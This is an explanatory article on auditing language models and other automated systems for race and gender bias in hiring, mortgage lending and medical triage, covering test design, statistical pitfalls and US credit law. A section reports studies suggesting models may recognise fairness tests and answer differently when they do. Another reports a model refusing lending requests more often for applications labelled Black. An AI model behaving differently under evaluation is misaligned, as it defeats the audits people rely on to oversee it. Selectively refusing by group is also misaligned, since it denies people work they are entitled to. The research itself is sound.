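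Publishing all four averages instead of a single gap would let readers calculate for themselves the effect of the label, the effect of the wording, their interaction and the total. Judging whether the screener's lower scores for the women's wording are justified would take separate evidence about the job, such as whether electricians who describe themselves as helpful do worse work.

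## Forty thousand requests to five models: how the test itself moves the result

An auditor who has decided what to change on a CV still has to choose what to ask the model to do. It can rate each applicant, accept or reject them one at a time, or rank several side by side. This choice may be another reason audits reach different results.

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested 14 models in several formats, using 600 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, with names that signalled race and gender. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14) and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher. When the models ranked several appeals together, the effect reversed for Asian claimants, who came 0.067 places below white ones (0.017 to 0.116), while Black claimants did about as well as white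 ones.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran tested whether format has the same effect in hiring, lending and medical triage. They specified their main test before collecting any data, then sent 40,726 requests to five models. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two with open weights, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5.

### The same profiles under three questions

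The profiles came from *AgentFairBench*, a public benchmark by Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026). Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 profiles without names in each domain and paired each one with 40 names, five for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, for a total of 480 applications per domain. Each model rated every application from 1 to 5. In a separate request, it made a yes-or-no decision on whether to shortlist the job applicant, approve the borrower or send the patient to urgent care, depending on the domain.

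For the rankings, the models saw four applications at a time and could give equal ranks. There were four conditions, each with 150 sets of applications per domain:

| Condition | Profiles in a set | What else differs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, race | The same profile four times | One name from each racial group | The usual paired test, with four applicants |
| Matched, irrelevant detail | The same profile four times | A hobby or neighbourhood; all names signal the same race and gender | To see whether models treat race differently from other irrelevant details |
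| Disguised | Four profiles of different quality | One name from each racial group | To measure the effect of race when no prompt looks like a test |
| Placebo | Four profiles of different quality | Four names that signal the same race and gender | To see how large a gap arises without any group difference |

In the placebo condition, the researchers assign the names to four made-up groups and analyse them as if the groups were real. Any gap they find must come from chance or a fault in the design.

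The disguised condition only works if no group gets better profiles overall. The researchers ensured this with a Graeco-Latin square, an arrangement that balances two things at once. In this example, 1 is the strongest profile and 4 the weakest:

| | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| Prompt 2 | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
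| Prompt 3 | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| Prompt 4 | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

In each prompt the applicants differ in quality, so the task looks like ordinary ranking. Across the four prompts, every group appears once at each quality level and once in each position. A model that ranks only by quality will therefore give every group an average rank of 2.5.

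### A small advantage in ratings and none in rankings

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons: three domains, three formats, and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian against white applicants, and women against men). None was significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. These are the hiring results for Black applicants, where a positive number favours them over white applicants:

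| Format | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Shortlisting | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Disguised ranking | +0.03 places | −0.15 to 0.20 |

The main test compared the gap between Black and white job applicants under rating and under ranking. The gap changed by an estimated 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk found. The choice of group is also a little odd, since Lukk found the ranking penalty for Asian claimants and not for Black ones.

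I think the small advantage in ratings is probably real. It appeared in four of the five models, and the advantage in lending was almost the same, at 0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074). But the lending interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, and the smallest of 36 p-values has to be below about 0.0014 to pass the correction on its own. Morla and colleagues also found small group differences in hiring scores when they tested four other models on profiles from the same benchmark. Four of their 34 tests remained significant after correction, all in hiring, and in each, profiles with white men's names had the lowest average score. The advantage is also in the same direction as in most newer models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and in the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

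The advantage is tiny, though, equivalent to one Black applicant in 21 getting an extra point. It made no detectable difference to who was shortlisted.

### The advantage of coming first

In the disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average (0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to moving up one place in about one ranking out of nine. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender. But the interval for the difference between the two includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that position matters more.

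The models therefore violate the assumption of no profile-order effect, but the balanced design keeps this from favoring any group. A working system may not balance the order. If an employer's software sorts applicants by surname, a model that selects applicants near the top of the list more often could favor some ethnic groups over others.

An apparent preference for a position is sometimes partly a preference for a label. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned on lists of candidates was best at finding the matching CV among 15 when that CV came first. The first CV always had the label "A", and when the researchers shuffled the labels, they found that much of the advantage came from the letter. Auditors should therefore randomise labels as well as positions.

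In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o evaluated people differently depending on whether a man or a woman came first, and the size of this order effect varied greatly between occupations. Human participants showed no such pattern. An auditor who balances the order over the whole study but not within each occupation could mistake the order effect for a gender effect that differs by occupation.

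### Why a tie between identical applications says little

The models gave equal ranks in every set of the matched race condition. The four applications had the same content and the instructions allowed ties, so equal ranks were the right answer. A model that would favour white applicants in a close call between two different CVs could also give equal ranks here, so the matched condition can't distinguish a fair model from a mildly biased one. All the evidence from rankings therefore has to come from the disguised condition, where the models never gave equal ranks.

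Lukk found something similar when models divided $10,000 among the claimants. If the appeals differed only in names that signalled race, the median model split the money equally every time. If the appeals also described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time. Lukk suggests that the models may have noticed the test and responded in a socially desirable way. As evidence, Lukk notes that models almost never split the money equally when otherwise matched appeals differed in the cause of the need, such as a layoff or a drinking problem.

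But many people would think the cause of someone's need should affect how much help they get. A hobby is a better comparison because it is as irrelevant as race. Vohra and Ravikiran's models also gave equal ranks in every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, which suggests a simpler explanation, that models treat identical cases alike.

Lukk also reports that the average racial gap in dollars rose from $36 in the obvious comparisons to $121 in the disguised ones, and concludes that ordinary paired tests understate bias. Some of that increase may be noise. The figures average the absolute size of each model's gap, which can't be negative, so random variation pushes them up. Each model saw 120 disguised sets for race. If awards vary by $500 for reasons unrelated to race, chance alone would produce an average gap of more than $50. When a model splits the money equally, chance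 produces no gap. A placebo condition would have shown how much of the $121 to expect from chance.

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model the requests it had received earlier and asked what each request was for. When the models chose from a list of possible answers, they identified every matched race comparison as a fairness test, but they also chose that answer for 74% of the placebo rankings, which compare no groups. When they answered in their own words, they identified 89% of the race comparisons and 5% of the placebo rankings as fairness tests, so the list seems to have suggested the answer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *EvalDetectBench* that a question can measure recognition well in one model but do little better than chance in another.

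There is some evidence that signs of a test can change the results. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in a donation task. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) made prompts for six open models look more like a gender-bias test, and the models became more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he". A model may have learned that text resembling a bias test usually continues in a certain way, so, as Gao and Kreiss point out, this shift doesn't require a separate internal "testing mode".

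Vohra and Ravikiran can't say whether recognition caused the ties, because the sets that models recognised were also the ones with identical content.

### When a null result is informative

If an audit finds no significant gap, either there is no gap that matters or the audit was too small to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran use three methods to distinguish these two cases.

One is to calculate the **detection floor**. An effect has an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level if it is about 2.8 times the standard error. For the gap between Black and white applicants, the floors were:

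| Domain | Rating (points) | Disguised ranking (places) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 | 0.251, or 0.074 with extra data |
| Lending | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.026 | 0.232 |

For shortlisting, the floor was about half a percentage point, which is low compared with the effects that similar tests have found. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used paired tests to look for many kinds of bias in language models and detected 52, ranging from 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

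Another method, the **equivalence test**, reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction (Lakens 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). In an example from *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients with back pain start to feel "slightly better" when their pain falls by 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, so a trial that rules out a difference of 9 millimetres has shown that the treatment makes no meaningful difference. The test succeeds at the 5% level if the 90% interval lies entirely within the chosen margins.

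Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects as their equivalence margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. In hiring, the 90% interval for the rating gap runs from about 0.01 to 0.084 points, so the advantage is above zero and smaller than the one Lukk found, though the upper end is close to the margin. "Equivalent" here means smaller than an earlier result, and an advantage that small can still be real and harmful.

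The original 150 sets of disguised hiring rankings were far too few for an equivalence test, so the researchers added 600 more after seeing the first result. They disclose this, and it is less worrying than adding data until an effect becomes significant, because they wanted a narrower interval. With all 750 sets, the gap was 0.008 places in favour of Black applicants, with a 90% interval from about −0.036 to 0.052, which rules out a penalty of 0.067 places.

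The hiring result is therefore conclusive for Black applicants, at least with these profiles and models. Vohra and Ravikiran describe it as covering any ranking penalty in hiring. That is too broad, because they report the equivalence test only for the gap between Black and white applicants. The extra rankings also included Asian applicants, the group Lukk found at a disadvantage, so Vohra and Ravikiran could run the same test for them.

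In lending and triage, the ratings also rule out an advantage of 0.090 points for Black applicants, but the rankings are inconclusive. The rankings' detection floors are two to three and a half times the penalty in question, so they could easily miss it.

The third method is to **plant a disparity** of known size in the data and check whether the analysis finds it. The researchers did this with the triage rankings:

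| Planted (standard deviations) | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates increase with the sizes of the planted effects, but only the two larger estimates are distinguishable from zero. Lukk's ranking penalty would be about 0.06 standard deviations on this scale, and the check doesn't show that the analysis could detect an effect that small.

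Planting a disparity in the rankings also skips an important step, because a real preference has to change the model's ranking before the audit can detect it. Suppose a model favours white applicants by a tenth of the difference in quality between neighbouring profiles. It would still rank every disguised set by quality, so the audit would miss a preference that could decide between two equally good applicants.

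### How an imbalance produced a false gap

Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether rewording the instructions changed the hiring ratings. With one new wording, Black applicants averaged 3.01 and white applicants 3.43. This 0.42-point gap is about nine times as large as the advantage Black applicants had in the main study.

The cause was a mistake in how the names were matched to the profiles. To save requests, this part of the study gave each profile only some of the 40 names. Suppose a program goes through a list of 12 profiles and a list of 40 names in step, restarting each list when it ends. Profile 1 gets names 1, 13, 25, 37, 9 and so on, which is only a quarter of the list. If the names repeat in the order white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, profile 1 always gets a white name. Something like this happened here, and the Black names ended up on weaker profiles. Even under the original wording,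 those profiles had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the profiles with white names.

When the researchers compared names on the same profiles, the new wording changed the racial gap by −0.01 standard deviations (−0.07 to 0.06). They then repeated the check with names from every group on every profile, and the false gap disappeared.

Anyone who analyses part of an audit can make the same mistake, because balance in the full design doesn't guarantee balance in a subset. A simple safeguard is to compare the average quality of the profiles each group received, using ratings from before the change.

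Morla and colleagues found a different error in their earlier draft. They had compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two identical runs, and the spread was about 2.4 times as large. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are. With normally distributed noise and no group effect, the expected ratio is 2.25, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing the spread of six values with the difference between two.

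### Why did the charity study find a reversal?

Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that ties may be part of the answer, since they allowed equal ranks and Lukk didn't. I doubt this explains much. When the applications differed in content, their models never gave equal ranks, and Lukk's models tried to in only 0.06% of the disguised race sets. In Vohra and Ravikiran's recalculation, Lukk's penalty for Asian claimants was larger in the disguised sets (0.075 places) than in the obvious ones (0.050).

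Differences in quality between the profiles seem a more likely explanation. Lukk's disguised sets combined appeals meant to be about equally deserving, so a name could decide between them. Vohra and Ravikiran combined strong and weak profiles, which makes a name much less likely to affect the result. They could test this by having the models rank four different applicants of similar quality.

They also ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 places lower (from 0.173 lower to 0.044 higher), and Black claimants' ratings were 0.193 points higher (−0.133 to 0.544). Both estimates are in the same direction as Lukk's, but neither is distinguishable from zero, so they are weak evidence that the reversal depends on the material.

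### Adding a company description

Karvonen and Marks (2025) present the larger challenge to the null result in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real CVs from information technology workers, with the names and pronouns changed, and asked whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. When the researchers added a company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black applicants and women.

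Adding Meta's description produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the passages about diversity left the gaps about the same. By comparison, Vohra and Ravikiran's interval for shortlisting excludes gaps of 1 point or more.

The company descriptions may have widened the gap partly by making the models stricter. Mistral Small, an open model, accepted 87% of applicants with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one, while its racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. When the acceptance rate is near 40%, more applicants are close to the cut-off, so the same preference changes more decisions. But if the applicants' underlying scores are normally distributed, a preference that produces a 2-point gap at 87% would produce a gap of only about 3.6 points at 40%, so most of the increase must have another cause.

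Vohra and Ravikiran's models shortlisted 56% of job applicants, but that average may exaggerate the room for a gap between groups. When Morla and colleagues tested a Claude Haiku model on the benchmark's hiring profiles, it advanced 99% of the strong applicants, 51% of the borderline ones and almost none of the weak ones. A name can change few decisions in such a mix. Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, used 111 real CVs from a single field.

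Vohra and Ravikiran also used different, newer models. Their prompts contained no company description or instruction against discrimination, and they changed only names, not pronouns. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody seems to have varied them one at a time. Karvonen and Marks included an instruction against discrimination in every prompt, so we also can't tell whether the company description would have had the same effect without that instruction.

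Other wording can have the opposite effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found that advertisements for achievement-oriented jobs, with words such as "competitive", lowered small models' recommendations for women, and that cooperative language partly reversed the drop.

Reasoning may also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran mostly switched it off, and when they turned it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap that Meta's description had produced, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of applicants. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, so an employer couldn't have found the problem by reading them. It would have to run a paired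 test with its exact prompt and cut-off, and repeat the test whenever either one changes.

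## Mortgage lending: testing models that are not told an applicant's race

Karvonen and Marks found hiring gaps that favoured Black applicants. An earlier audit of mortgage decisions, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), found large gaps against Black applicants. The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the most advanced models, whether a lender should approve a mortgage and at what interest rate.

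The researchers started from 1,000 real applications in the 2022 records that American lenders have to disclose. The records supplied the loan amount, the property's value, the applicant's income and debts, and the state. The researchers added race, stated outright as Black or white, and a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. The model judged every application with all six combinations of race and score, which took 6,000 requests.

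The public records contain no credit scores, so the researchers invented them. All other attributes appear in combinations that real applicants had, so the design is close to mixed randomisation.

When told the applicant's race, GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval for 96% of white applicants and 87% of Black applicants. The researchers then replaced the stated race with either a distinctively Black or white name, or the city with the largest or smallest share of Black residents in each state. In another test, they kept the stated race and told the model to "use no bias in making this decision".

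| What the prompt contained | Black–white gap in approval (percentage points) | Black–white gap in interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | −8.5 | +0.35 |
| Name only | −1.3 | +0.10 |
| City only | −0.3 (not significant) | +0.06 |
| Race stated, with the instruction | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.14 |

The instruction removed the approval gap and 60% of the interest-rate gap. A lender that checked only approvals would have missed the remaining rate gap. Telling the model to comply with fair lending law worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

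To test whether the gap came from the label "Black" hurting applicants or the label "white" helping them, Bowen and colleagues also sent the applications without stating a race. Compared with those applications, the label "Black" lowered approvals by 7.7 points and "white" raised them by 0.8, so nearly all of the gap came from a penalty for Black applicants.

The penalty was larger for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the rate gap 0.47 points. On an average loan of $334,000, that rate gap costs about $99 a month, or $35,700 over 30 years.

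### The gap in credit-score points

Bowen and colleagues also express the racial gaps as differences in credit score. A 61-point increase in credit score, one standard deviation in the experiment, raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so the approval gap of 8.5 percentage points equals about 120 credit-score points (8.5 / 4.3 × 61). The same increase lowered the interest rate by 0.69 percentage points, so the rate gap equals about 30 credit-score points.

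The 120-point figure is less reliable than it looks because it uses 4.3, an average of two very different effects. A 61-point rise in score increased approval by 1.9 percentage points for white applicants and 6.7 for Black applicants. Using the effect for white applicants, a score would have to fall by about 270 points to reduce approval by 8.5 percentage points, far more than the experiment's 150-point range. Using the effect for Black applicants, it would have to fall by 77 points. The interest-rate figure is similar whichever group's effect is used (34 or 29 points), so it is the better one to quote.

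Credit-score points are also a poor way to compare models. When the researchers repeated the test with seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Claude 3 Sonnet approved 97% of applicants and had an approval gap of only 1.1 percentage points. That gap is equivalent to roughly 75 credit-score points, because credit scores also had little effect on the model's approvals. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a much larger gap of 32 percentage points, but this is equivalent to only 67 credit-score points.

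Across the models, the average equivalent was 52 points for approvals and about 22 for interest rates. All eight models recommended higher rates for Black applicants. Two had no detectable approval gap, and a third approved everyone.

Claude 3 Opus often refused to answer, giving a usable answer for 74% of the applications labelled Black and almost all of those labelled white. Among the applications it answered, it approved 74% of the Black applicants and 84% of the white ones, a gap of 10 points. If a lender counted refusals as not approved, the gap would be 29 points.

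### Do newer models show the same gap?

The results Bowen and colleagues presented in January 2026 still came from the 2024 models. Other researchers have tested different models and found mixed results.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) told five open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the applicant's race. When given detailed applications, four of the five had a larger racial gap in interest rates than Popick (2022) found after adjusting for similar risk factors. But these models are hardly newer than the ones in the original audit.

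Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It gave different answers within 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. The standard error of the gap is about √22 / 1,500, or 0.3 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out, for these applicants, a penalty as large as the 1.3 points that GPT-4 Turbo applied to Black names.

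In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* and in the 18-model test of credit ratings, the differences were small and favoured Black applicants. Newer models therefore probably don't show the large approval penalty.

There is less evidence on interest rates. Every model that Bowen and colleagues tested had a rate gap, including those with no approval gap, but none of the tests on newer models covered rates. Someone could check whether a current model has a rate gap by sending it the original 6,000 requests.

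### Credit models that never receive race

Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to hand mortgage decisions to an off-the-shelf chatbot. An ordinary underwriting model estimates the risk of default statistically from data on past loans. American lenders leave race out of the model's inputs to comply with the law, so changing only an applicant's race can't change the model's decision. An audit that tests for race this way will always measure an effect of zero, no matter how much the model's decisions differ between racial groups.

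In a separate test, Bowen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 approved loans with the borrowers' true credit scores but not their race. It still recommended interest rates that were on average 0.30 percentage points higher for the Black borrowers. After adjusting for credit score, debts and loan size relative to the property's value, the gap fell to 0.06 points and was no longer statistically significant, so most of it came from attributes correlated with race.

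Suppose a lender's model ignores race but lowers an applicant's chance of approval from 70% to 50% if they live in certain postcodes. These postcodes are home to 60% of group B's applicants and 10% of group A's.

| Group | Live in the affected postcodes | Approved there | Approved elsewhere | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 70% | 68% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 70% | 58% |

Two applicants who differ only in their group always get the same decision, so the effect of race is zero. But postcode acts as a proxy for race, so group B's approval rate is (0.6 − 0.1) × 20 = 10 points lower.

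An auditor can measure the effect of postcode by switching the postcode instead of the race. The AMCE of living in an affected postcode is −20 points. The auditor can repeat this for every other suspected proxy, then multiply each effect by the difference in the attribute's frequency between the groups to find how much it adds to the gap. If a short credit history has an effect of −10 points, and 50% of group B and 30% of group A have one, it adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 points to the gap.

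Adding up the contributions like this only works if the attributes don't interact. Suppose instead that the 20-point cut applies only to people with short credit histories, and that 30% of each group has one. If histories are unrelated to postcodes, 18% of group B and 3% of group A face the cut, and the gap is 3 points. If everyone in group B with a short history lives in the affected postcodes, 30% of the group faces it, and the gap is 5.4 points. The auditor therefore needs to know how often the attributes occur together. The general formula is

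outcome gap = Σₓ Y(x) × [p_A(x) − p_B(x)]

where Y(x) is the chance of approval for applicants with the combination of attributes x, and p_A(x) and p_B(x) are the frequencies of that combination in the two groups. The same Y(x) applies to both groups because the model doesn't know which group an applicant belongs to.

### Whether the postcode predicts default

The auditor cannot learn from these tests whether the lender has a good reason to use postcodes, because fictitious applicants never repay or default. People in the affected postcodes may default more often than others with the same income and credit score, perhaps because a large local employer is closing. Or the model may have learned a false pattern from a few bad loans. The auditor would find the same 20 points in a component audit either way, and would need repayment records to tell the two cases apart.

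*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) used such records for 79,251 personal loans from an American online lender. The lender's automated model used neither race nor gender. The researchers reasoned that if the model had priced every borrower's risk correctly, loans to each group would have earned about the same return.

Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. Black borrowers had therefore received favourable rates relative to their actual risk, and women unfavourable ones. Coots and colleagues concluded that neither the lender's aversion to risk nor differences in how people shop for loans could explain the gaps.

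The lender withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a similar model on the same inputs. Their model underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. A paired test of this model would have shown no effect of gender, even though women were paying too much.

Adding race and gender to the model corrected both errors, but a lender that did this would be engaging in disparate treatment. The change would also have lowered approvals by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised them by 1.5 points for women. Leaving race out had helped Black borrowers here, so a race-blind model can err in a group's favor as well as against it.

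Comparing returns can also miss discrimination. A lender that rejected Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly would pass the test, since people who never got a loan don't appear in the data. The comparison also requires the borrowers' race, which American lenders generally aren't allowed to collect outside mortgage lending. The lender in the study had estimated race from borrowers' names and addresses, and Coots and colleagues note that such estimates may understate racial disparities.

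Even with repayment records, small samples can leave the question open. Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the Black and white borrowers in their 1,000 real loans fell behind on payments. They took this as a sign that charging Black borrowers more would not maximise profit. But the estimated difference was 1 percentage point with a standard error of 4 points, and only about 10% of borrowers fell behind. The data are compatible with Black borrowers falling behind nearly twice as often as white borrowers, or much less often.

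### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Even if postcodes predict default, the lender might not need them. Lenders often look for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning a model that predicts default about as well but produces a smaller gap between groups. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how this search works in practice.

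Lenders usually begin by reviewing the model's inputs. They exclude protected attributes and look for other inputs closely correlated with them. Some keep red, yellow and green lists of forbidden, doubtful and acceptable inputs. For models that strongly affect customers, they also compare outcomes between groups and, if the gap is large enough, search for an alternative model.

The most common method is to drop one input, retrain the model, and measure how its accuracy and the gap change. A few firms train thousands of candidate models, then choose the one with the smallest gap among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original.

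Dropping an input is a different experiment from switching its value, because it involves retraining the model. Without postcodes, the retrained model may give more weight to something else that differs between the same areas, such as property values. In the example, dropping postcodes might only shrink the gap from 10 points to 6. The lender can use a component audit to choose which inputs to drop first, but has to retrain the model to learn how much of the gap remains and how much accuracy is lost.

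Lenders make a business decision about how much accuracy to give up, and many of the interviewees said their firms would accept almost no loss. One complained that modellers treated a change of one millionth in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they couldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

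Many lenders also keep demographic data away from the people who build the models, for fear of disparate treatment. The builders may therefore have to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Black and colleagues report that some firms now let one team both build and test models, with a clear separation between the two steps.

### US credit law after the 2026 rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction because of race, sex, age and several other attributes. A lender that used a language model that penalized Black applicants could face a claim of disparate treatment. The postcode model falls under disparate impact, unless the lender chose the postcodes because of who lives there. The federal regulator changed its position on disparate impact in 2026.

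The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), was published on 22 April with an effective date of 21 July. It removes the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact, and states that there is no disparate-impact liability under ECOA. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau had never taken that position before, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal. WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* explains the bureau's argument that ECOA's wording, unlike that of some other anti-discrimination laws, doesn't provide for disparate impact.

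The rule doesn't settle what ECOA itself prohibits. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the act as covering disparate impact. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's new reading. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, which Black and colleagues describe as prohibiting disparate impact too. The postcode model could therefore still be illegal, especially for mortgages.

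The rule may change what lenders do even if courts reject its reasoning. Lenders interviewed before the final rule said they tested their models mainly because government examiners expected it, and that they worried less about private lawsuits. If examiners stop asking about disparate impact, many lenders will probably put less effort into looking for less discriminatory alternatives.

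## Hiring tools in use: four million screening decisions and the Workday lawsuit

Coots and colleagues could study a lender's model because the lender shared its records. Vendors of hiring software seldom share theirs, so most audits of AI in hiring test general-purpose language models instead of the products employers buy. The main exception is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It covers 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics.

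Pymetrics screens applicants with 12 or 16 online games rather than their CVs. The games measure traits such as processing speed, planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database by how they play. The model gives every applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5, on average 58% of a position's applicants. A position drew about 2,400 applications on average, so Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection.

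### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces American employment discrimination law. Under its rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, between a group's selection rate and the highest group's rate is a warning sign of adverse impact, the employment-law term for disparate impact.

The hypothetical screener advances 39% of group B and 54% of group A, a ratio of 39/54 = 0.72, so it fails the four-fifths rule. If it treated group B's applicants as it treats equally qualified applicants from group A, 46% of group B would advance, and the ratio would be 46/54 = 0.85, which passes. But the employer could also treat the groups equally by applying group B's stricter standard to everyone. Group A's rate would then fall to 51%, and the ratio would be 39/51 = 0.76, which still fails.

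A decision-maker can also pass the test while discriminating. In Kline and colleagues' audit, the researchers assigned names at random, yet the contact rate for Black-sounding names was 0.92 times the rate for white-sounding names.

Bommasani and colleagues count a position as having adverse impact only if the difference is also statistically significant. With rates of 54% and 39%, significance requires about 85 applicants from each group.

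### Gaps that disappear in the total

Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled all the company's recommendations and found no ratio below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, but not when they tested each position separately.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to white applicants | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
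| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The last column includes a correction for testing hundreds of positions. Without it, the figure for Black applicants is 17.6%.

The positions with adverse impact were popular, receiving 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. These are shares of applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes them as shares of applicants. Among Black applicants, 30.70% applied to at least one such position.

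Stanford HAI explains the contrast with the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Positions with no disparity can also dilute the disparity at others. If a quarter of a group's applications go to positions with a ratio of 0.6 and the rest go to positions with a ratio of 1.0, the pooled ratio is about 0.9, as it was for Black applicants here. I suspect dilution contributed more than cancellation, because very few positions had adverse impact against white applicants.

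The gaps at these positions were large. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most-recommended group, they would have received 11,513 more recommendations from 39,986 applications, or 29 per 100 applications. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because chance helps determine both which positions cross the threshold and which group is recommended most.

Another weakness is that 62% of applicants didn't report belonging to any of the four groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm, because they missed some affected applicants and had to skip positions where fewer than 30 people stated their race. They are likely right about the number of people affected, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race differ from those who don't.

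The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model before use. Bommasani and colleagues don't establish why this failed. One possible reason is that the people who apply to a particular bank differ from those in the test dataset, so a model that recommends groups equally often in the test dataset may not do so among the bank's applicants.

### What the records add, and what they leave out

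An auditor using fictitious profiles could not have produced these figures, because they depend on how many Black applicants each position attracts, how those applicants play the games, and where their scores fall relative to the cut-off.

The records also show how the same person fared with different employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. That share would have been about 3% if rejections had been independent across positions and had occurred at the average rate of 41.8%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were never recommended, compared with about 1 in 6,000 under the same rough calculation. Applicants could take the tests only once every 330 days, so a poor result also affected their applications to other employers during that time.

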